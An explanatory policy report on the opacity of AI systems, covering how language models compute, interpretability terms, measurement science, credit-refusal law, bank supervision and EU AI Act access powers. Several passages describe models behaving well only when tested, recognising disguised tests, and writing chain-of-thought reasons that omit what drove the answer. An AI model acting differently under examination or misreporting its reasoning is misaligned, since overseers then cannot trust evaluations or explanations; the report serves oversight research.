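# The opacity of AI systems as a policy problem, and public research on monitoring their internal states

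## What makes an AI system a black box, and what are its internal states?

An AI system is a black box, or opaque, when people can see its inputs and outputs, but those who must judge it cannot follow how it works. The leading example today is the large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents. Developers can write down every arithmetical step such a model performs, but they cannot reliably say why it gave one answer rather than another. This has become a policy problem because regulators and courts usually want reasons before they approve a product or assign fault. Several governments now fund research on examining and monitoring what happens inside models.

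Whether a system counts as a black box depends on who is trying to understand it. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson et al., 2024) applies the term to a model whose inner reasoning is completely hidden from its user. The paper comes from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains Britain's measurement standards. By its definition, a bank's loan-scoring formula may be a black box to the customer even if the bank understands it fully. Large language models are opaque even to their developers because of how the models compute.

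### How a language model computes

Before a language model can work on text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, one step mixes information between positions, so that the list for "bank" comes to differ according to whether "river" or "loan" stood earlier in the sentence. A second step reworks each list separately. If $H_l$ stands for all the lists as they enter layer $l$, the layer computes, in simplified form,

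$$H_{l+1} = H_l + f(H_l; W_l)$$

where $f$ is a fixed recipe of multiplications, additions and a few simple curves, and $W_l$ is the set of numbers by which the recipe multiplies. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score $s_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The formula $p_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$ turns those scores into probabilities. Software draws one token accordingly, adds it to the end of the text and runs the whole procedure again for the next.

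The numbers in $W$ are the model's weights, and training sets their values. An algorithm runs the model on enormous quantities of text and, at each step, adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next token more probable. Later rounds of training reward the kinds of answer that the developer prefers. The numbers in $H$ and the intermediate results inside each layer are activations, which the model computes anew for every input.

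A single unit of a network shows the difference between weights and activations. Suppose it receives the numbers 2, 1 and 3 from the layer below, and its weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.2. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, which gives an activation of 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6. If the first number falls to 0 and the weights stay the same, the sum becomes −0.4, and a common rule that replaces negative sums with zero makes the activation 0.

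The only difficulty here is the quantity of numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion weights in 96 layers, and each layer passes 12,288 numbers per token to the next. One token therefore produces about 1.2 million activations, not counting intermediate results. Current models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights (Tran 2026, *Brokerage in the Black Box*).

Anyone who has the weights can repeat the calculation, but that alone explains very little. The weights have no labels because no programmer chose them one by one. A single activation often plays a part in many unrelated contexts, and a concept that a person would recognise tends to be spread over many activations. Effects also depend on each other, because the curves in $f$ can make a change that matters for one input do nothing for the next. Tran concludes that even full access to the weights may not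 reveal the causal path to a particular output. Tran also counts the random draw at the end as a source of opacity. This is less convincing, because software can fix the draw so that the same input gives practically the same output every time, without making the causal path any clearer.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

People who complain that AI systems are opaque may mean different things. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical expertise in the people affected, and the complexity of the systems themselves.

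Companies keep models secret partly to protect a commercial lead. According to Tran, they also argue that someone with the weights could retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Governments increasingly regard weights as a security asset. Secrecy is the only source of opacity that disclosure removes. A judge who receives a model's code and weights still needs training or an expert adviser to understand them.

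Some AI systems are too complex for even an expert adviser to explain. Burrell's example was a small network that recognises handwritten digits, of the sort that students build as an exercise. She could see all of it and knew how it worked, but its inner units did not correspond to loops, bars or any other part of a digit that a person would pick out. She attributes this to a mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and the scale at which people reason. The same problem appears in language models, which are larger. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, yet specialists who have studied those models for years still cannot reliably explain a given output.

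Researchers still need access to begin working on complexity, specifically white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and activations. An examiner with black-box access can only send inputs and collect outputs. White-box access lets the examiner record activations while the model runs, alter some of them midway to see whether the output changes, or retrain a copy. A developer can grant this access to one examiner on its own premises without publishing the model. White-box access does not make a model any simpler, so a language model examined this way is still a black box in the sense that matters to a regulator. Some writers use "white-box AI" to mean something different, a system simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree.

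### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

Policy documents often use "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably to mean the opposite of opacity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American counterpart of NPL, distinguishes them in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. That information can include the training data, the intended uses and who decided to deploy the system. Explainability is "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". Interpretability concerns "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". NIST associates transparency with what happened, explainability with how the system reached a decision, and interpretability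 with why it reached that decision.

If a bank refuses someone a loan, transparency would let her learn that software scored her application and what data it used. Explainability would let her see how the software turns such data into a score. Interpretability, in NIST's sense, would let her understand why her own score was low and what a low score means. A system can offer a lot of transparency but little explainability or interpretability. NIST points out that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair, but that it is hard to establish whether an opaque system is accurate or fair.

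Even measurement institutes do not agree on the vocabulary. Adel and colleagues define explainability as the ability to explain clearly *why* a system arrives at its outputs, which is the question NIST assigns to interpretability. Researchers who study the insides of models use interpretability to mean research that explains a model's behaviour from its weights and activations, which is closer to what NIST calls explainability. From here on, this report uses interpretability in the researchers' sense, because that is the sense that matters for monitoring internal states. It uses explainability for the broader aim of giving people usable reasons, with or without looking inside the model. NIST is revising the framework that contains its definitions. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the changes that the White House ordered in July 2025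 include removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which bears on these terms.

An explanation of a model's output can be useful even if it doesn't draw on the model's internal states. LIME, a method Adel and colleagues describe, makes many small changes to one input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula approximates how the model behaves on similar inputs. In a well-known demonstration, LIME's inventors deliberately gave an image classifier a fault by training it on pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. The classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, and LIME highlighted the snow. Tran cites the case as a sign of how far machine classification departs from human categories, but it also shows that an outside method can detect a crude fault. Tran's stronger objection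 is that different methods of this kind can attribute the same output to different features. When they do, at least one of them gives the user an incorrect explanation of the output.

### Readable numbers and inferred properties

Interpretability researchers hope to do better by starting from activations. The term "internal state" covers both a model's activations at a given moment and the properties people infer from them. The activations are much more trustworthy than the inferred properties, because the computer running the model holds them in memory and a line of code can print their exact stored values.

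Examiners would like to know whether a model expects to be tested, because a model that behaved well only under examination would pass and then misbehave in use. But no location in memory holds the answer. Researchers have to define what "expects to be tested" means for a machine, collect some inputs that resemble tests and others that resemble ordinary use, and look for a pattern in the activations that separates them. The usual tools are probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect one property, and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of learned features. Either can pick up the wrong property. If the test questions happen to be formatted more tidily than the ordinary requests, the detector may respond to the formatting instead, even though its readings are exact and repeatable.

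Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought can be read without a probe, but it is an output, which the model produces token by token in the same way as the answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so later steps depend on the text, and models solve many hard problems only with its help. Yet other influences on the answer can pass through the activations without appearing in the text. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by giving models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even where it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. A chain of thought is therefore indirect evidence about an internal state, though sometimes good evidence. Outsiders may not see the original text, since some developers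 show users only a summary.

### What makes a number a measurement

In metrology, the science of measurement, people routinely infer a hidden property from a readable one. A thermocouple, a common industrial thermometer, produces a voltage. As Adel and colleagues explain, people can convert that voltage into a temperature only because someone has calibrated the device by comparing it with a set of known temperatures. An AI system's activations are like the voltage, and whether the system "expects to be tested" is like the temperature, although this property lacks the agreed definition that temperature has.

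Metrologists begin with the measurand, which *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". Because the definition refers to intention, the person measuring must decide in advance what the number should represent. A nurse who puts a thermometer in a patient's armpit measures the temperature of the armpit. If she wants the temperature deep in the body, she needs a correction or a different site. Measuring whether a language model expects a test requires similar choices, including which version of the model to measure, at which point in the text, and what would count as expecting a test.

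A result also needs a statement of uncertainty, the doubt about the true value that remains after the measurement. A reading of 38.6 °C, give or take 0.2, indicates a fever, but the same reading give or take 2 is compatible with good health. Adel and colleagues call a measurement without an uncertainty incomplete. Counts and categories also need a statement of uncertainty, and most claims about AI systems are of these kinds. Possolo, Bruce and Watters (2021), in *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy*, give the example of a technician who finds 63 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among 100 cells. The technician might report 63 give or take 8, roughly the square root of the count, because another smear of the same blood would give a somewhat different number. The technician also needs a standard for what a neutrophil is, just as someone who counts a model's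 deceptive answers needs a standard for deception. For a category, the uncertainty can be stated as probabilities, such as a 93 per cent probability that a particular base in a strand of DNA is adenine and a 7 per cent probability that it is one of the other three bases.

A measurement result is traceable if an unbroken, documented chain of comparisons connects it to an agreed reference, with each comparison adding some uncertainty. One can check a thermometer against melting ice, or against a better thermometer that has itself been checked against a better one, and so on back to the national standard. NIST's *Mercury Thermometer Alternatives* warns that thermometers often show no visible sign of damage, so the owner can be certain of one only by testing it again. Thermocouples drift in high heat, so NPL built one containing a small metal ingot, whose known melting point is used to recalibrate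 the device in place. No comparable reference yet exists for properties such as "expects to be tested". Such properties could still be measured, since Possolo and colleagues accept that qualitative properties can be traceable to a reference that the relevant community recognises, though never to the international system of units. They add that a traceable result may still be unfit for its purpose because its uncertainty is too large.

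A thermometer can meet all these conditions and still mislead a doctor who uses it to measure how ill a patient is, because some serious illnesses cause no fever. Used that way, it lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the concept people say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for things like personality that nobody can check directly, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. AI researchers have adopted it because of problems with benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks they use to score models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) observes that benchmarks, unlike rulers and scales, indirectly measure abstract concepts that have no definite metric. Following Wallach and colleagues, it recommends first making the loose everyday concept precise, then designing an instrument for that precise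 version, and only then producing numbers.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several checks to make once a test has produced results, including whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the concept, whether scores predict later performance, and whether results correlate with tests of similar things and only with those. Applied to internal states, the last check would mean that two detectors of "expects to be tested", built from different examples, should agree with each other but not with a detector of tidy formatting. However, weak correlations can reflect the nature of the concept rather than poor measurement, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compared fifty-six benchmarks in this way. Two detectors may disagree because one is faulty or because their builders meant different things by "test", and nobody can tell which unless the builders wrote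 down beforehand what they intended to measure.

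## Why does opacity trouble regulators?

Opacity makes four tasks harder for regulators of banks, hospitals or cars: requiring reasons for a decision, establishing cause and fault after harm, approving a system before people use it, and noticing when it changes. The difficulty with reasons is easiest to see in consumer credit, because American lenders have had to explain refusals to applicants since the 1970s, long before any of them used neural networks.

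### Reasons for refusing a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and a federal rule called Regulation B sets out what a lender must tell someone it turns down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the rule, interprets it as requiring the lender to give the principal reasons for the refusal, but not a set number of them. Under the wording reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, a lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or of a qualifying score. The duty is still fairly modest, since a lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how or why that factor counted against the applicant. But it must name the factors that actually decided the outcome, because applicants need them to correct errors in their files, improve their chances next time or recognize possible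 discrimination.

Suppose a lender requires a score of 650 and uses a simple formula. Everyone starts with 680 points, then loses 60 if they have less than two years of credit history and one for each percentage point by which their debt payments exceed 20 per cent of income. An applicant with six months of history who spends 30 per cent of her income on debts loses 70 points and ends with 610. Her short history is plainly the principal reason she is refused, because removing that penalty would raise her score to 670 and get her the loan, while removing the debt penalty would raise it only to 620.

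Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network that takes several hundred inputs. The network treats this applicant as the formula did, but nobody can read that from its weights, so the lender uses a method that explains outputs from outside. If the method makes only small changes to her application, as LIME can, changing her history to five or seven months will make no difference to her score, while slightly lowering her debts will raise it. The method will therefore identify her debts as the reason. SHAP, another method, divides the gap between her score and the average score among the inputs. If most applicants have long histories, SHAP will attribute most of the gap to her short one. A lender that relied on the small changes would tell her to pay down her debts, which would not get her the loan.

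A few more trials would expose the mistake in this example, but when many inputs affect one another, the number of combinations grows too fast to test them all. Ten inputs, each either kept or swapped for a typical value, give 1,024 combinations, and 300 inputs give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Methods for explaining neural networks therefore test only a tiny share of them. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed the methods' weaknesses for the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that advises financial supervisors. They report that small changes to the input can drastically change the explanation, that a model's owner can manipulate explanations to mislead, and that there is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. The last weakness seems the most serious for a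 lender whose notice has to be true.

In May 2022 the CFPB issued *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) and announced that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) told the law firm's clients that a lender might therefore break the law merely by using a model too complex to yield reasons. A second circular, printed in the Federal Register (2024) nearly two years later, dealt with lenders that use AI and pick the nearest reason from the government's sample form.

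On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a Federal Register notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It gave three grounds: it now wanted to issue guidance only where that would reduce the burden on firms, it was cutting back its own enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The bureau complained that much of its past guidance went beyond the statutes, but it did not single out either circular. In the reading of the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, the bureau did not question the analysis in any of the documents.

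The duty to give reasons still applies because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. A lender with an unreadable model must still give the applicant the true principal reasons, although it now has less cause to expect the bureau to check. Applicants can sue, and bank supervisors still ask about explanations. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), one factor in the examiners' risk scoring is whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for a refusal notice. The EU's AI Act gives people a comparable right to an explanation for some decisions.

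### Cause and fault after harm

Investigators can sometimes establish fault without understanding the network involved. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, then repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The board did not need to know why the classification changed, because logs recorded each label and discarding her positions was a design choice that engineers could identify and change. The board blamed the crash mainly on the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

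The inquiry succeeded because the car's software had separate parts that passed readable results to one another. Tran notes that Tesla has chosen opaque end-to-end networks over this modular design. An investigator could record every activation in such a network without finding an entry labeled "bicycle".

AI agents also make it hard to divide fault among companies. Suppose a bank's agent pays a fraudulent invoice. One company trained the underlying model, a second wrote the agent's instructions and sold the product, and the bank gave it access to accounts. An investigator with good logs can rerun the episode with different instructions to see whether the agent still pays. If it doesn't, the instructions contributed, but a better-trained model might have refused to pay under the original ones. To judge whether the model's developer was careless, the investigator needs to know what in the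 training produced the weakness and whether a competent developer would have found it.

Regulators can avoid part of this problem by deciding in advance who is responsible for the harm, as liability law does when it presumes a defect. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework generally leaves the bank accountable even for AI embedded in a vendor's product. The framework also favours records detailed enough to reconstruct significant actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Such rules get customers their money back but don't identify what other banks using the same model need to fix.

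### Approval before use, and changes afterwards

An engineer can calculate from a bridge's design how it will bear loads that nobody will ever test, but someone examining an opaque model has to rely mostly on how it performs on test cases, which often share the faults of the model's training data. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a dangerous example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but another system, which learned readable rules from the same records, produced a rule that asthma *lowered* the risk of death.

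Hospital records showed that asthmatic patients with pneumonia were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A system that learned from these records to treat asthmatics as low-risk and send them home would have deprived them of that care. Further testing on the hospitals' records would have made the error look correct, since the records contained the same pattern. Researchers could delete the rule from a model they could read, but they could not tell what similar errors a neural network had learned, so they decided against using the network on patients. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan cites the unpredictability of models as an obstacle to using them in defence and other areas where lives are at stake.

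Approval also effectively lapses if the system changes, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it unclear what counts as a change to an AI model. Anyone who holds the weights can check whether two copies are identical, but comparing them reveals little else. If the penalty for a short history in the credit formula above rose from 60 points to 80, a regulator could work out who would now lose a loan. After a developer retrains a network, a great many of its weights will differ slightly, and a regulator can't tell from a list of the differences whom they affect.

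Identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour either. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports the OCC's view that a single validation may not be enough when prompts or vendors' modifications can alter a system's behaviour. Steptoe adds that an agent with new permissions may carry a different risk even if the model is unchanged. For AI that government agencies use, Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a "material-model-change trigger", a legal test for when an update amounts to amending the rule that the system applies and so requires fresh procedure. The idea is sound, but applying the test to an opaque model would mean comparing outputs on a chosen set of cases, which would miss a change that affects only other cases.

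### How bank supervisors manage

Bank supervisors have worried about opaque models for longer than most regulators. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned that credit ratings from a "black box" that bank staff did not understand well would inspire no confidence. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared guidance on model risk from authorities in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Few of the documents mentioned explainability, but most implied a need for it by calling on directors to understand a model well enough to challenge it, independent reviewers to judge whether it was conceptually sound, and users to question results that made no sense.

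The guidance calls for the most scrutiny of the riskiest models, and complexity raises a model's risk rating. The models that are hardest to explain therefore face the strongest demands for explanation, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic. Authorities also differ over models that banks buy from vendors. The United Arab Emirates' central bank considers a vendor's model unfit for use if the purchasing bank does not fully understand it, while Japan's regulator accepts a review based on the best information available.

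Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use some models that fall short of the standard of explanation if they perform "unambiguously and significantly" better than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be small, and the bank would have to accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and an automatic cut-off for extreme situations. If a model helps set a bank's capital, the money the bank must hold against losses, supervisors could limit the model to certain kinds of lending or set a minimum for its results. The comparison of performance is the proposal's weak point, because a bank can demonstrate an advantage only in the years for which it has data, and supervisors worry most about years unlike those.

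American policy has changed since that paper appeared. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Under the guidance, banks should generally validate a model before first using it and monitor it afterwards. Where a reviewer cannot practically assess the theory behind a model, the agencies suggest measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models, so a bank may satisfy them without explaining how its model works.

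The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance as too new and fast-moving, which left out the systems that are hardest to explain. The OCC's risk report that spring had listed "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC's November framework partly fills the gap, though it creates no new requirements. Examiners weigh seven factors, including how much damage a wrong decision would do, whether it can be reversed, how independently the system acts, and how explainable it is. The OCC puts consequences ahead of sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

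In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46 per cent said that they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34 per cent claimed complete understanding. The firms were assessing themselves, and even the developers of a large neural network would not claim to understand it completely. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues attribute the partial understanding to the use of models from outside suppliers. If that is right, the survey mostly reflects secrecy and lack of expertise, which better contracts and training could reduce, and to a lesser extent the complexity that would remain.

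### Is opacity the real problem?

The philosopher Alex John London thinks that demanding explanations is a mistake, at least in medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies mood. Doctors accept both because the evidence shows that they work. London adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so preferring treatments that make sense can do harm. For example, doctors used to give certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, on the reasonable theory that the irregular heartbeats led to sudden death. In 1989, a randomised trial found that patients taking two of the drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo.

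London proposes that regulators verify an AI system's accuracy and reliability on a specific task and restrict it to that task. Tran also takes drug regulation as a model, and stresses the measures that accompany trials: phased approval, monitoring after sale and compensation for people who are injured. Good trials matter more than a plausible explanation when a system reads only one kind of scan.

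The argument is weaker for a system without a specific task, such as a chatbot or an agent. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Monetary Authority of Singapore's observation that banks may have no correct answers to check some newer uses of generative AI against. A developer may also update a model every few weeks, whereas a drug doesn't change between the trial and the pharmacy.

Rare failures are a harder problem, because of simple arithmetic. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each use, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

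$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

as the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible. After 10,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day in a system that people use a million times a day. To bring the limit down to one in a million, an examiner needs about three million clean tests. Even then the result holds only if the tests resemble real use, and attackers look for inputs that nobody tested.

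More tests do not help if the system can detect that it is being tested. Unlike a pill, Volkswagen's diesel cars could do this. Their software turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the excess by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving, which suggests that London's approach can still work if examiners disguise their tests well enough. Disguising tests is harder with language models, which sometimes recognise tests that were meant to look like real use.

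Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, accepts that opacity is a problem and blames the choice of model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. She also denies that readable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful categories such as age or income. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. A model with three short rules based on age, sex and the number of past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Florida.

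Rudin's case is strong for credit decisions. A lender with a readable model can state its true reasons without a separate explanation method, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues likewise suggest that developers should have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. People can see a readable rule and object to it, but the rule can still be unfair. One of the three rules, for example, predicts rearrest for every man aged 18 to 20. The main limit on Rudin's argument is that nobody has built a readable model that can write software or converse as a large language model does. Requiring readability for those uses would in practice ban AI from them.

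Other critics object that human officials are opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), argue that people hold AI to a higher standard than they apply to one another. Human explanations can be unreliable. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most failed to notice, and many justified their choice by features of the face they had rejected. A model is in one respect easier to test than a person, because an examiner can rerun an application thousands of times, changing a single fact each time.

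Institutions can be as hard to understand as individuals. Caputo describes how American law has dealt with expert agencies that judges could not understand. It makes clear who is responsible and requires agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information. Courts then often ask whether a decision was plausible rather than correct. Caputo acknowledges that this process can be slow and laborious. A recent revision of one air-quality standard changed a single number, but took three years and a 200-page preamble.

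These devices work on people partly because people face consequences for the reasons they give. A lawyer can cross-examine an official, a court can hold an agency to its stated reasons in the next case, and an employer can dismiss someone who lied. A model's written reasons don't bind it in this way, and Turpin and colleagues found that they may omit what actually drove the answer. A model's mistakes can also spread more widely than one person's. Loan officers have different prejudices and make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one of them refuses unfairly can try another bank. If many banks buy the same model, she will meet the same mistake at each of them.

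## What does the law require when a system cannot be explained?

No major AI law obliges a developer to explain a model's output from its weights and activations. Legislators have mostly asked for things a company can supply without understanding its model, such as a manual, a risk report, a test result or compensation for an injured customer. The European Union has gone furthest in giving officials access to a model's internals. Since August 2026 they have been able to demand a developer's weights, but no one is required to interpret them.

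### Manuals and overseers

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and reserves many of its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as credit scoring, hiring, school admissions and border control. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. The duties fall on the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and on the deployer, who uses it, such as a bank that buys a credit-scoring system.

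Article 13 of the EU's amended AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that state how accurate the system is, what might make it less accurate and what risks it could pose. The instructions must describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so this requirement apparently doesn't cover a system that has no such ability.

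A user can interpret a system's output even when nobody can explain how the system produced it. Suppose a classifier gives a scan a score of 0.8 and, according to the manual, 80 of every 100 patients with that score turned out to have cancer. The doctor knows what the score means and can act on it, even if neither she nor the provider knows how the network arrived at it.

*Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people overseeing a system in use to understand its limits, notice anomalies, avoid trusting it too much, override it and stop it. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". The article therefore seems to require no more than the available tools allow, even if those tools are poor. Yet it relies on these people to deal with whatever risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements,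 which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The remaining failures are likely to be ones that nobody anticipated, and an overseer who sees only outputs would struggle to spot them.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for the products in Annex I, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The legislators cited delays in producing the technical standards companies would use to comply and in setting up the national authorities that would check compliance.

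### The right to an explanation

*Article 86* is the provision closest to the American duty to give reasons for refusing credit. It applies to most Annex III systems. If a deployer bases a decision on such a system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". A bank might answer that software scored her application, that a loan officer followed the score, and that her short credit history counted most against her. This requires less than explaining the model itself, which the deployer often cannot inspect when it comes from a vendor. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups that campaigned for the right, asks for more in *Consumers' right to explanation under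 AI decision making* (2026), arguing that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

The start date of this right is unclear. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth, so on paper the right has applied since 2 August 2026. However, another amended provision exempts operators of high-risk systems that were already on the market before the postponed duties start, unless the design changes significantly. Read literally, the exemption covers everything in the Act except its outright prohibitions. A bank using a scoring system first sold in 2025 could then refuse an Article 86 request today, and keep refusing after December 2027 as long as the design had not changed significantly. Public authorities would have until August 2030 to comply. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, but for now the right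 seems to have little practical effect.

Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may therefore remain secondary to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Since 2018 the GDPR has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that are fully automated. Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human takes part. But the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, narrowed this difference in 2023. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

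The Court explained what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit inadequate. The agency cited trade secrets in resisting a full explanation. The Court held that she was entitled to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computing step would meet that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different data about her would have led to a different result.

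A company can meet that suggestion without understanding how its model works internally. In the earlier example, the loan applicant scored 610 and needed 650. The lender could rerun its model with two years of credit history instead of six months and report that she would then have scored 670. A court could check that statement by running the model again, even if no one understands the network. But for a model with hundreds of inputs, there may be many such statements, and the company chooses which to report. The "principles actually applied" test is harder to meet. A company may be able to list a large neural network's inputs and estimate their influence, but an estimate from a separate explanation method may not describe what the network did.

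The Court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Austria had a rule that generally denied people access when it would expose a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR. The judgment helps when a company refuses to explain its system, but it settles much less about what the law requires when the company is unable to explain it.

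### The power to look inside

The AI Act treats general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, separately from high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the 2026 changes did not change the dates for these duties. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

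Under Article 92, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, may evaluate a model when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers that affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets one program send inputs to another and receive its outputs, so it normally gives only black-box access. Source code adds little for a language model, because it specifies the calculation but does not contain the weights.

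The *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, settled how far the access can go. It lists the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model", which together amount to white-box access. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and the developer may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the examiners did, which is sensible because a developer that saw the tests could train its next model to pass them.

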